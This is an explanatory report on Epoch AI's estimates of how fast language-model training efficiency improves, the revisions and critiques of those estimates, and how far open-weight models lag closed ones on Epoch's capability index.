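# Epoch AI on algorithmic progress and the gap between open and closed AI models

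## How Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress in language models

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute in San Francisco that collects data on artificial intelligence and measures how fast it is changing. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering data on hundreds of machine learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, and donors support its research. It takes no position on policy. Epoch AI's *For press* lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the institute measures, among its collaborators. In its work on how AI capabilities spread, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 how quickly language models come to need less computation for the same performance, and reported that year on how far freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones. It has also commented on the low training cost that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for one of its models.

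A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on numerical parameters, or weights, which are set by training. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks through fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower values of both are better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

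Developers also decide who gets the finished weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a release open-weight if anyone can download the parameters, and closed if people can access the model only through the developer's own service. Some closed models are used only inside the company.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that when greater efficiency makes it cheaper to train a model to a given level of capability, more groups can afford to do so (the "access effect"). The richest developers can also use the savings to train more capable models on their existing budgets (the "performance effect"), so capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their lead. When a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it.

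### Algorithms, chips and budgets

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two causes of such falls. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations. For the processors common in machine learning, operations per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Training methods also improve, so a given result takes fewer operations. The amount a developer chooses to spend is separate from both.

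Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cheaper chips and larger budgets do not count towards it, but better data usually does. Epoch AI's current page on the subject, *AI software progress*, includes data quality and training techniques alongside algorithms.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2014, a training run of 10^22 FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 2014 terms, meaning that a developer using 2014 methods would have needed that much compute to get the same result.

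### The data and the equation

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the rate of progress mostly from published results. It covers over 400 language models, drawing on about 200 papers and 25 evaluations that the researchers ran themselves. It measures performance by perplexity on WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and on the older Penn Treebank. Researchers have reported scores on these texts for many years, so a recurrent network from 2012 can be compared with a transformer from 2023.

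About 231 of the models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the analysis needed. Some papers contributed a dozen near-identical models, so Ho and colleagues kept at most three per paper in the main analysis, which removed roughly 50 more. They also left out models that look up text while running, compressed models, and models trained by distillation (training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), because they expected these to scale differently. The estimate therefore excludes gains from distillation, which is one of the cheaper ways to catch up with a leading model.

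The starting point is a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error due to the model's finite size, and the third is the error due to finite data. These terms shrink as N and D grow, respectively, and the exponents α and β determine how fast.

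This law has no place for time. Ho and colleagues added it by replacing N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the publication year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A network with a billion parameters from a later year thus counts as though it had more than a billion by the standards of the reference year. Substituting these into the law gives

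L = E + (A/N^α) · exp(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · exp(−b(Y − Y₀))

where a = αα′ and b = ββ′. Fitting this equation to the data yields a, b, α and β, and hence the rates α′ = a/α and β′ = b/β. Efficiency in this set-up depends on the date alone, so every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, disputes that assumption.

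A rate of exponential growth converts directly into a doubling time. For effective data it is T_D = (β/b) · ln 2, and for effective parameters T_N = (α/a) · ln 2. Training compute is approximately C ≈ 6ND, or about six operations per parameter per token. Because compute is a product of the two, their growth rates add:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data doubled every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. Doubling effective compute is the same as halving the compute needed to reach a fixed loss, so researchers use both phrases for the same number.

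In the fit that Ho and colleagues preferred, nearly all the progress is in the data term. The rounded coefficients are β = 0.030 and b = 0.038, with a close to zero, and the formula gives a halving time of a little over six and a half months. (The published median, from refitting the equation to 100 random resamples of the data, is 6.1 months.) The division between data and parameters is not very reliable. In the Epoch AI newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho recalls that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain to parameters, while the total for compute changed much less.

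### Choosing among 90 specifications

There are many reasonable ways to write such an equation. Progress might act on parameters, data, or both. Each benchmark might need its own constants. Transformers might have their own exponents, or the exponents might change over the years. Ho and colleagues tried 15 structures, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme coefficients), for a total of 90 combinations.

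They compared these specifications using leave-one-out cross-validation, which involves fitting the equation to every language model except one, predicting the missing model's results, and repeating this for every model. They chose specification 7, which gives each benchmark its own A and B and shares all other parameters across benchmarks. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Specification 10 predicted slightly better, but it has more parameters and produces a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, while a reader wants a single rate.

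In specification 14, one of the rejected specifications, progress acts only through the exponents, so newer methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. This specification predicted about as badly as those with no progress, and Ho and colleagues concluded that the effect was negligible in their data. Ho has since given weight to small-scale experiments in which the savings did grow with scale.

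The preferred result held up under most of the variations they tried. Adding the irreducible loss E, which the main version sets to zero because the data can't determine it reliably, gave 5.4 months. Allowing for vocabulary size gave 5.5, and modelling the correlation between results from the same paper gave 4.5. The definition of training data mattered more. Counting every token a model saw, including repeats, gave medians of 3.0 or 1.7 months depending on how they treated missing information, and the interval around the 1.7-month estimate included no progress. Ho and colleagues distrust that definition because a model learns less from a text each time it sees it again, and the models in some papers were trained for hundreds of passes over their data.

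They also tried a much simpler method, picking a level of performance and checking how much compute later models used to match it. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months. At these rates, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.0 or 1.7 a year, noticeably slower than the headline estimate. These results each depend on a handful of models and on the choice of reference point, so they cannot overturn the statistical estimate, but they are a reason to take the slower half of its interval seriously.

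### Two versions of one paper

The most commonly quoted estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. Ho and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. The two versions report different results, although both support the same rounded figure, and citations often mix them.

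| | Preprint, March 2024 | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred specification | 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, across specifications | 7.8 months (95% interval 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (90% interval 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Compute-equivalent gain of the transformer | 7.2 times (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 times (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5) |
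| Compute-equivalent gain of the Chinchilla law | 2 to 4 times | 1.25 to 1.6 times |

The preprint's abstract gives an estimate of 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 from the preferred specification. The abstract of the NeurIPS version also gives 8 months, but its interval of 2 to 22 comes from the pooled estimate across specifications. The repeated figure of 8 months doesn't show that the preferred specification's estimate fell from 8.4 months to 6.1 between versions, which raised the estimated rate of progress from about 2.7 to 3.9 times a year.

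Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the revision. They rechecked the data and corrected errors, and they changed how they pooled the specifications. The preprint combined the ten best, several of which could be variants of a single structure. The final version combines the best variant of each structure, so it reflects more of the variation in results between structures.

The wide interval, 1.7 to 22.5 months, is labelled 90% in the abstract and an appendix but 95% in the main text. Another appendix gives pooled 95% limits of 0.9 and 24.6 months, so the "95%" in the main text looks like a slip.

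The code also had a bug, which Parker Whitfill found. Ho says that it "didn't change the numbers very much", and after an update to the data now restates the 2024 result as a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. The pooled NeurIPS median of 7.5 months is also equivalent to a factor of 3 a year. That is the safest figure to cite from the paper, provided the interval is cited with it. The interval runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, which is equivalent to a range from more than 130 times a year down to 1.4 times. Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fast end.

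Epoch AI's researchers also tested whether the pace of progress had changed, by letting the rate differ before and after a cutoff year. With a 2017 cutoff, progress was clearly faster in the later period, but with the other cutoffs they tried, up to 2020, the difference was usually marginal. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a sharp acceleration, but noted that their data could easily miss a weaker one.

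### How much came from compute

Between 2014 and 2023, on a simple extrapolation, better methods did as much for performance as multiplying compute by 22,000. That is 14.4 doublings in nine years, or one every 7.5 months, matching the pooled estimate. (The preprint has the same 22,000, though its own pooled figure of 7.8 months would give nearer 15,000.)

For physical compute, Ho and colleagues relied on *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which found that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. They converted this into growth of "around one-million-fold" and multiplied the two factors to get a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. The million-fold figure is somewhat high, because it requires 20 doublings, and nine years at that rate gives only 18, or growth of about 260,000-fold. Using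 260,000 instead lowers the total to about 6 billion, and physical compute then accounts for about 56% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, a little less than the "slightly under two-thirds" in their paper.

Compute still contributed more than algorithms, but the margin depends on the halving time used. Under the preferred specification, algorithms double effective compute every 6.1 months and hardware spending doubles physical compute every 6 months, so their contributions are nearly equal. The claim that compute mattered more therefore relies on a Shapley value decomposition, a technique from game theory that credits each factor with its average contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. With this method, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the performance gains to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

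The share varies widely with the pair of models compared. Efficiency accounts for 44% of the gain between a 2012 recurrent network and an improved 2016 one in the revised table (the 40% ceiling matches the preprint's figures). It accounts for 5% of the gain between an early 2018 transformer and OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2. Ho and colleagues suspect that the share fell because spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved once developers began to build very large models around 2018, not because algorithmic progress slowed. They call the individual percentages illustrative because these rest on point estimates with no intervals.

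Epoch AI separately estimated the contribution of only one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use. The researchers refitted the equation to 103 transformers and 127 other models, adding a factor that lowers the loss for transformers only. In the refitted equation, transformers have 5.4% lower reducible loss. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, achieving the same reduction with compute alone would take 9.6 times as much (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). This multiple is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain for a training run of 10^25 FLOP; at 10^22 FLOP it is 8.4. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 23% of all the algorithmic gains over the nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. The "3x to 46x" in the NeurIPS version's closing summary is left over from the preprint.

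The Chinchilla law showed developers how to divide a compute budget better between parameters and data. Epoch AI's March 2024 summary of the research equated this with 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress, but the final version's gain of 1.25 to 1.6 times equals only about two and a half to five months at the pooled rate.

### Limits that the paper states

Ho and colleagues' estimate covers only pre-training and excludes everything developers do to a model afterwards. That omission has become more serious since they wrote. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model is in use.

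The method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better data. If a 2022 model needs half as many tokens as a 2020 model, its designers may have found a better way to learn from text or chosen better text. In one experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size cut a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so this change to the data lowered it more than three years of algorithmic progress would. Developers have also enabled models to process longer stretches of text at once. By a rough calculation in the paper, this may have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did.

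The newest models also tend to use both the best algorithms and the most compute, so a regression has trouble separating their effects. More data of the same kind would help only a little. Ho and colleagues suggest experiments as the better way to value particular innovations, since an experimenter can change the method and hold the compute fixed.

The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. No later model in the data matches an earlier one while using even 10,000 times less compute. This is partly unavoidable, because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model large enough for such a saving to be visible. But some innovations help only in large training runs, and some older designs beat the transformer in very small ones. Ho and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a developer could match a much larger model by applying every modern technique to an extremely small one.

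## What the efficiency estimate measures, and how it has been revised

The factor of 3 a year in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper covers only pre-training. It does not measure how quickly a follower can reproduce a leader's latest advance. Later estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year, and much of that spread is because researchers measured different things.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates an improvement of about 3 times a year, but in the cost of running open-weight models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That is weak evidence about the cost of training them, so the matching estimates may not support each other.

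### Lines and equations

The simplest way to estimate the rate is to pick a benchmark score, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them, and draw a line through their compute over time. This requires no theory of how compute produces capability, but only a handful of models define each line, and the slope can change drastically with the score chosen. Another way is to fit one equation to all the models at once, as Epoch did for its main estimate in 2024. This uses more of the data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the equation.

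Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the second method to benchmark scores instead of perplexity. Google DeepMind funded the work, and two of its researchers were co-authors. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

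C = k · log F + b

In the estimate, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The value of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes within a generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

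That estimate depends on only twelve Llama models. The first two generations give estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20 because its k is lower, which leaves more of the improvement to be explained by algorithms. The intervals for the three generations range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Other methods in the same paper gave central estimates of 9 to 20 times a year, including about 10 from lines through the models that used the least training compute.

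In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured capability instead by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, counted in human working time. They estimated a threefold efficiency gain per year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

### Catching up with a model that already exists

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest estimates. Scher used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025, and drew a separate trend line for every five points on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Training compute fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of 57 in a weighted average of the lines, which Scher rounds to 60.

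The median is a safer estimate than the average. Individual trend lines showed efficiency gains of about 2 to 30,000 times a year, and the steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, but algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When a critic suggested that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the result, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44, while the median stayed at 16.

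Some of the measured saving also shifts compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Scher considers such running costs minor for most purposes. The critic disagreed, but expected the training compute needed to match one leading DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold over the following year, not far from Scher's forecast of 20-fold.

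Scher's lines measure catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. This can be faster than progress in the best models because a follower can distil the leading model or use it to generate training data, knows that the goal is achievable, and may know something of the leader's methods. Ho points out in the Epoch AI newsletter that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't let a developer reach higher ones with the same compute.

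Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, and Scher objects to this. Excluding them makes sense for estimating how fast the frontier would advance on a fixed compute budget, because distillation would distort that estimate. But distilled models should be counted when the question is how soon others can afford a capability.

Ho's own estimate, in the February 2026 newsletter essay, is about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho describes this as a personal judgement based on the published estimates, and says it might be different on another day. Post-training supports a higher figure, because it gave early reasoning models a gain equivalent to roughly ten times the compute on some science and mathematics tests. Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 supports a lower figure. The two models took about the same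 training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Ho converts that difference to an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 1 to 50 across Llama generations |
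| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up progress | 20 times (overall judgement) | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Ho, February 2026 | All training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |

All of these intervals include a factor of 3, so the later work does not rule out the original figure. It does give reasons to expect faster progress, especially in catching up.

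### How much comes from better data

If methods became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds a gain that large hard to explain by architecture, because the two models are not very different in design.

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that the missing factor is mostly data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter heavily, add synthetic text generated by other models, and pay specialist companies for material aimed at the tasks they care about. Distillation can also greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so only developers who already have access to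 a teacher can make this saving.

Ho agrees that data matters a great deal but doubts that it explains everything, because studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid progress.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 per year. This is much less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the separate reductions.

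This is good evidence that data accounted for most of the gain in small, public training runs, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which favor models trained on particular kinds of text, and their largest run used millions of times less compute than a leading model. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well.

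### Differences between laboratories

The 2024 paper assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year, and Whitfill shows how this can bias the result. If laboratories with better methods also tend to use larger datasets, the regression attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods instead let laboratories use less data, the regression overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which pattern held.

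There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. Effective data grows at the rate b/β in that paper's equation, so underestimating β overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while Whitfill takes Ho and colleagues' fitted value to be about 0.04. If the experimental value is right and b is unchanged, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate by a factor of about nine.

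The correction divides the exponential growth rate, ln 3, by nine, rather than the factor of 3 itself, so the estimate falls from 3 times a year to 1.13. At that rate, halving the compute needed would take nearly six years. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

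Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating, but doubts that several different methods would all find rapid progress by coincidence. This only partly answers the objection, because Whitfill's argument applies to nearly every estimate based on models that laboratories chose to build, though not to controlled experiments.

### Savings that grow with the size of the training run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran such experiments on methods introduced between 2012 and 2023. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard for language before 2017. They also built a "retro" transformer by replacing four newer components with older equivalents.

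Most of the individual improvements saved little compute. In the smallest runs, at about 10^15 FLOP, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and the retro version was already 4.7 times as efficient. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that it saves a larger factor of compute in a larger training run. The newer components made almost no difference to how quickly loss fell as compute grew.

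Two points are enough to show how far this might go. Compute rose 30-fold between them and the advantage rose about fourfold, so the advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42:

log(26/6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

26 × (10^23 / (3 × 10^16))^0.42 ≈ 14,000

At 10^23 FLOP, an LSTM would need about 14,000 times as much compute as a transformer. The original version of the paper puts the total gain at 21,400 times for the largest compute budgets of 2025. That total includes about a factor of two from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

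The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rebalancing. Developers had been following a 2020 scaling law (the "Kaplan" law) that put too much of a growing compute budget into parameters and too little into data. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting this improves efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP and about 7 at 10^23. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the rebalancing account for 91% of the 21,400-fold gain.

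For 2012 to 2023, the period in Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper, the same method gives an efficiency gain of 6,930 times, or 2.23 times a year. Much of this growth reflects larger training runs using the same two ideas, not a steady supply of new ones. The rate also depends on the model used for comparison. The efficiency of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer grows by about 63% a year as training budgets rise when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary modern transformer.

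The main weakness is the extrapolation. No run exceeded 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17, so the result at 10^23 lies about six orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data. Few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs for large runs, and a better-tuned one might scale better. The paper also relies on published estimates for improvements in data.

Gundlach and colleagues revised the paper in November 2026. The measured advantages rose slightly, to 7.9 and 29 times, but the total for 2012 to 2023 fell to 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The original total was within a factor of about 3 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated, while the revised total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The uncertainty is still large. Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to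 35,860, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year.

Progress looks slower at small scale. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same data and model size. Its records imply that training efficiency has improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year since GPT-2. Some of the winning techniques may not work in larger models.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) uses the LSTM result to argue that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is mostly a product of its method. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only built larger ones, its advantage over the LSTM would have kept growing, and the method would have recorded this as continuing algorithmic progress. Byrnes, who disclaims expertise in the subject, guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer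 and Chinchilla, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge tests but cost $73 to train instead of about $43,000. The 600-fold saving over seven years could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that slow algorithmic progress is compatible with a large fall in cost.

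One reader of Byrnes's essay defended Epoch AI's method, arguing that the 2024 dataset contains transformers of many sizes from many years, so the regression should have found no progress if later models had been no better than earlier ones with the same compute. But Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the effects of compute and date are hard to separate in the data. Another reader listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Gundlach replied that these fell outside the period the paper was meant to explain.

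Ho largely accepts the point about scale, and says that almost all existing estimates were misleading because they counted gains from better data and larger training runs as gains from new algorithms. But Ho does not think one set of small experiments is conclusive. Capabilities improved in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

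### Who benefits from a published method

Publishing a new method widens the ratio between a large and a small developer's effective compute if the method saves a larger factor of compute at larger scales, but leaves the ratio unchanged if that factor is the same at every scale. In the two-point extrapolation above, each tenfold increase in budget raises the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 2.6. A developer with 10^18 FLOP gains about 110-fold by switching from an LSTM, while one with 10^23 FLOP gains 14,000-fold. Their budgets differ by a factor of 100,000, but after the switch their effective compute differs by a factor of about 12 million.

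*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which treats Gundlach and colleagues' finding as conclusive, illustrates the extreme case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer can afford more compute, so a small laboratory may not benefit from newly published ones.

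The real effect is milder, since the transformer helped even in the smallest runs that Gundlach and colleagues tried. A small developer can still reach a given capability more cheaply than before, but it gains less from the same publication than its larger competitors do. However, if Patel and Han are right that small models benefit most from careful data selection, a published dataset could help a small laboratory more than a large one.

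## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

There are two ways to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The lag is the time, usually given in months, between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a given day. When closed models improve steadily, the score gap is roughly their rate of improvement multiplied by the lag. If they gain one point a month, open-weight models that are six months behind trail by six points. If both groups speed up to two points a month, the lag is still six months but the score gap doubles to 12 points. If no better closed model is then released for six months, open-weight models catch up without improving any faster.

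### A year behind in 2024

Epoch AI published a report on the question in November 2024. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told Time that the best open models performed as well as closed models had about a year earlier. The researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018. They compared the leading ones on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and also looked at training compute. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4. On WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the same catch-up took more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

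"Open" here means that people can download the model. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for open-source software, published a stricter definition in October 2024 that also requires developers to share training data and code. Meta's Llama models do not meet that definition. Meta's terms also forbid military use, though Meta can do little to enforce them once someone has downloaded a model.

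Training compute gives the same lag for this pair. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the first open-weight model in its data to use at least that much was Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. After that, compute became a poor guide to performance. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B in December 2024 with about a tenth of the compute. In October 2025, Llama 3.1 405B was still the largest open-weight training run in Epoch AI's data, while xAI's closed Grok 4 had used an estimated 13 times as much compute. Open-weight developers were falling further behind in compute while their models stayed within months of the leaders, which is an example of catch-up progress.

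Time reported in 2024 that the gap could shrink further if Meta released Llama 4 as an open model. Meta did release it openly in April 2025, but Llama 4 Maverick scored only 133.5 on Epoch AI's general capability index. Chinese developers, rather than Meta, kept open-weight models close to the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, had scored 138.0 in January, and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 143.0 in March.

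Meta has since changed course. A later Epoch AI table lists its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a company's servers. It scored 155.1, higher than any open-weight model scored in that table. Claude Opus 4.6, the first closed model to score as high, had come out only two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the lag would have fallen to about two months. A few companies' decisions about what to publish can therefore change the measured lag as much as technical progress does.

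### One score from many benchmarks

The gap can vary widely between benchmarks. In early 2025, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's o1 scored 20 percentage points higher than Microsoft's Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics). Phi-4 was then the best downloadable model on both tests. Neither figure measures the lag in months, and the comparison was soon out of date because DeepSeek released the far stronger R1 on 20 January 2025.

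The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. It relies on item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In the basic form of the model, each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI fits the equation to all the results at once.

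The units of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between them. New results can also shift old scores, so scores from different editions of the index are not safe to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the average gap of 7 points to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, o3 had risen from 144 to 147 while GPT-5 stayed at 150, which left under 3 points between them.

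### The October 2025 estimate

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and rounded this to three months in its headline. The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch AI plotted the highest score each group of models had reached over time. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag at each score, and the vertical distance is the gap on each date. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up when its score is not significantly lower than the closed model's, even if it is slightly lower.

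These four pairs from the October 2025 data show how much the lag varied:

| Closed model | Score | Open-weight model | Score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.6 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 125.3 | 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 129.7 | 1 month |
| o1-mini (high), September 2024 | 136.8 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 138.0 | 4 months |
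| o1 (high), December 2024 | 140.6 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 139.6 | 5 months |

The "high" setting lets a model reason at greater length before answering.

In the last row, OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024 and DeepSeek released the updated R1 on 28 May 2025, 162 days later. No closed model before o1 had scored as high as 139.6. But the original R1 had scored 138.0 on 20 January, and if that is close enough to o1's 140.6 to count as a tie, the lag is only 34 days. The lag grows to about seven months if an open-weight model has to score higher than o1. In the May 2026 edition, the updated R1 is still slightly below o1, at 142.2 against 142.8, while a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released on 25 July 2025 scores 145.8.

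The same pair can therefore give a lag of one, five or seven months. Averaging over many score levels reduces the effect of any single release, but the average still depends on how catching up is defined.

The 2024 and 2025 headline figures measure different things, so they do not show that the lag fell from a year to three months. Cottier used individual benchmarks to estimate how far the best open model trailed in late 2024, while the October 2025 figure averages nearly three years of results on a composite index, the ECI. The two approaches give similar lags for GPT-4, at 16 and 14 months. They differ far more for November 2024, when Cottier's report came out, because the ECI places Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then less than five months old.

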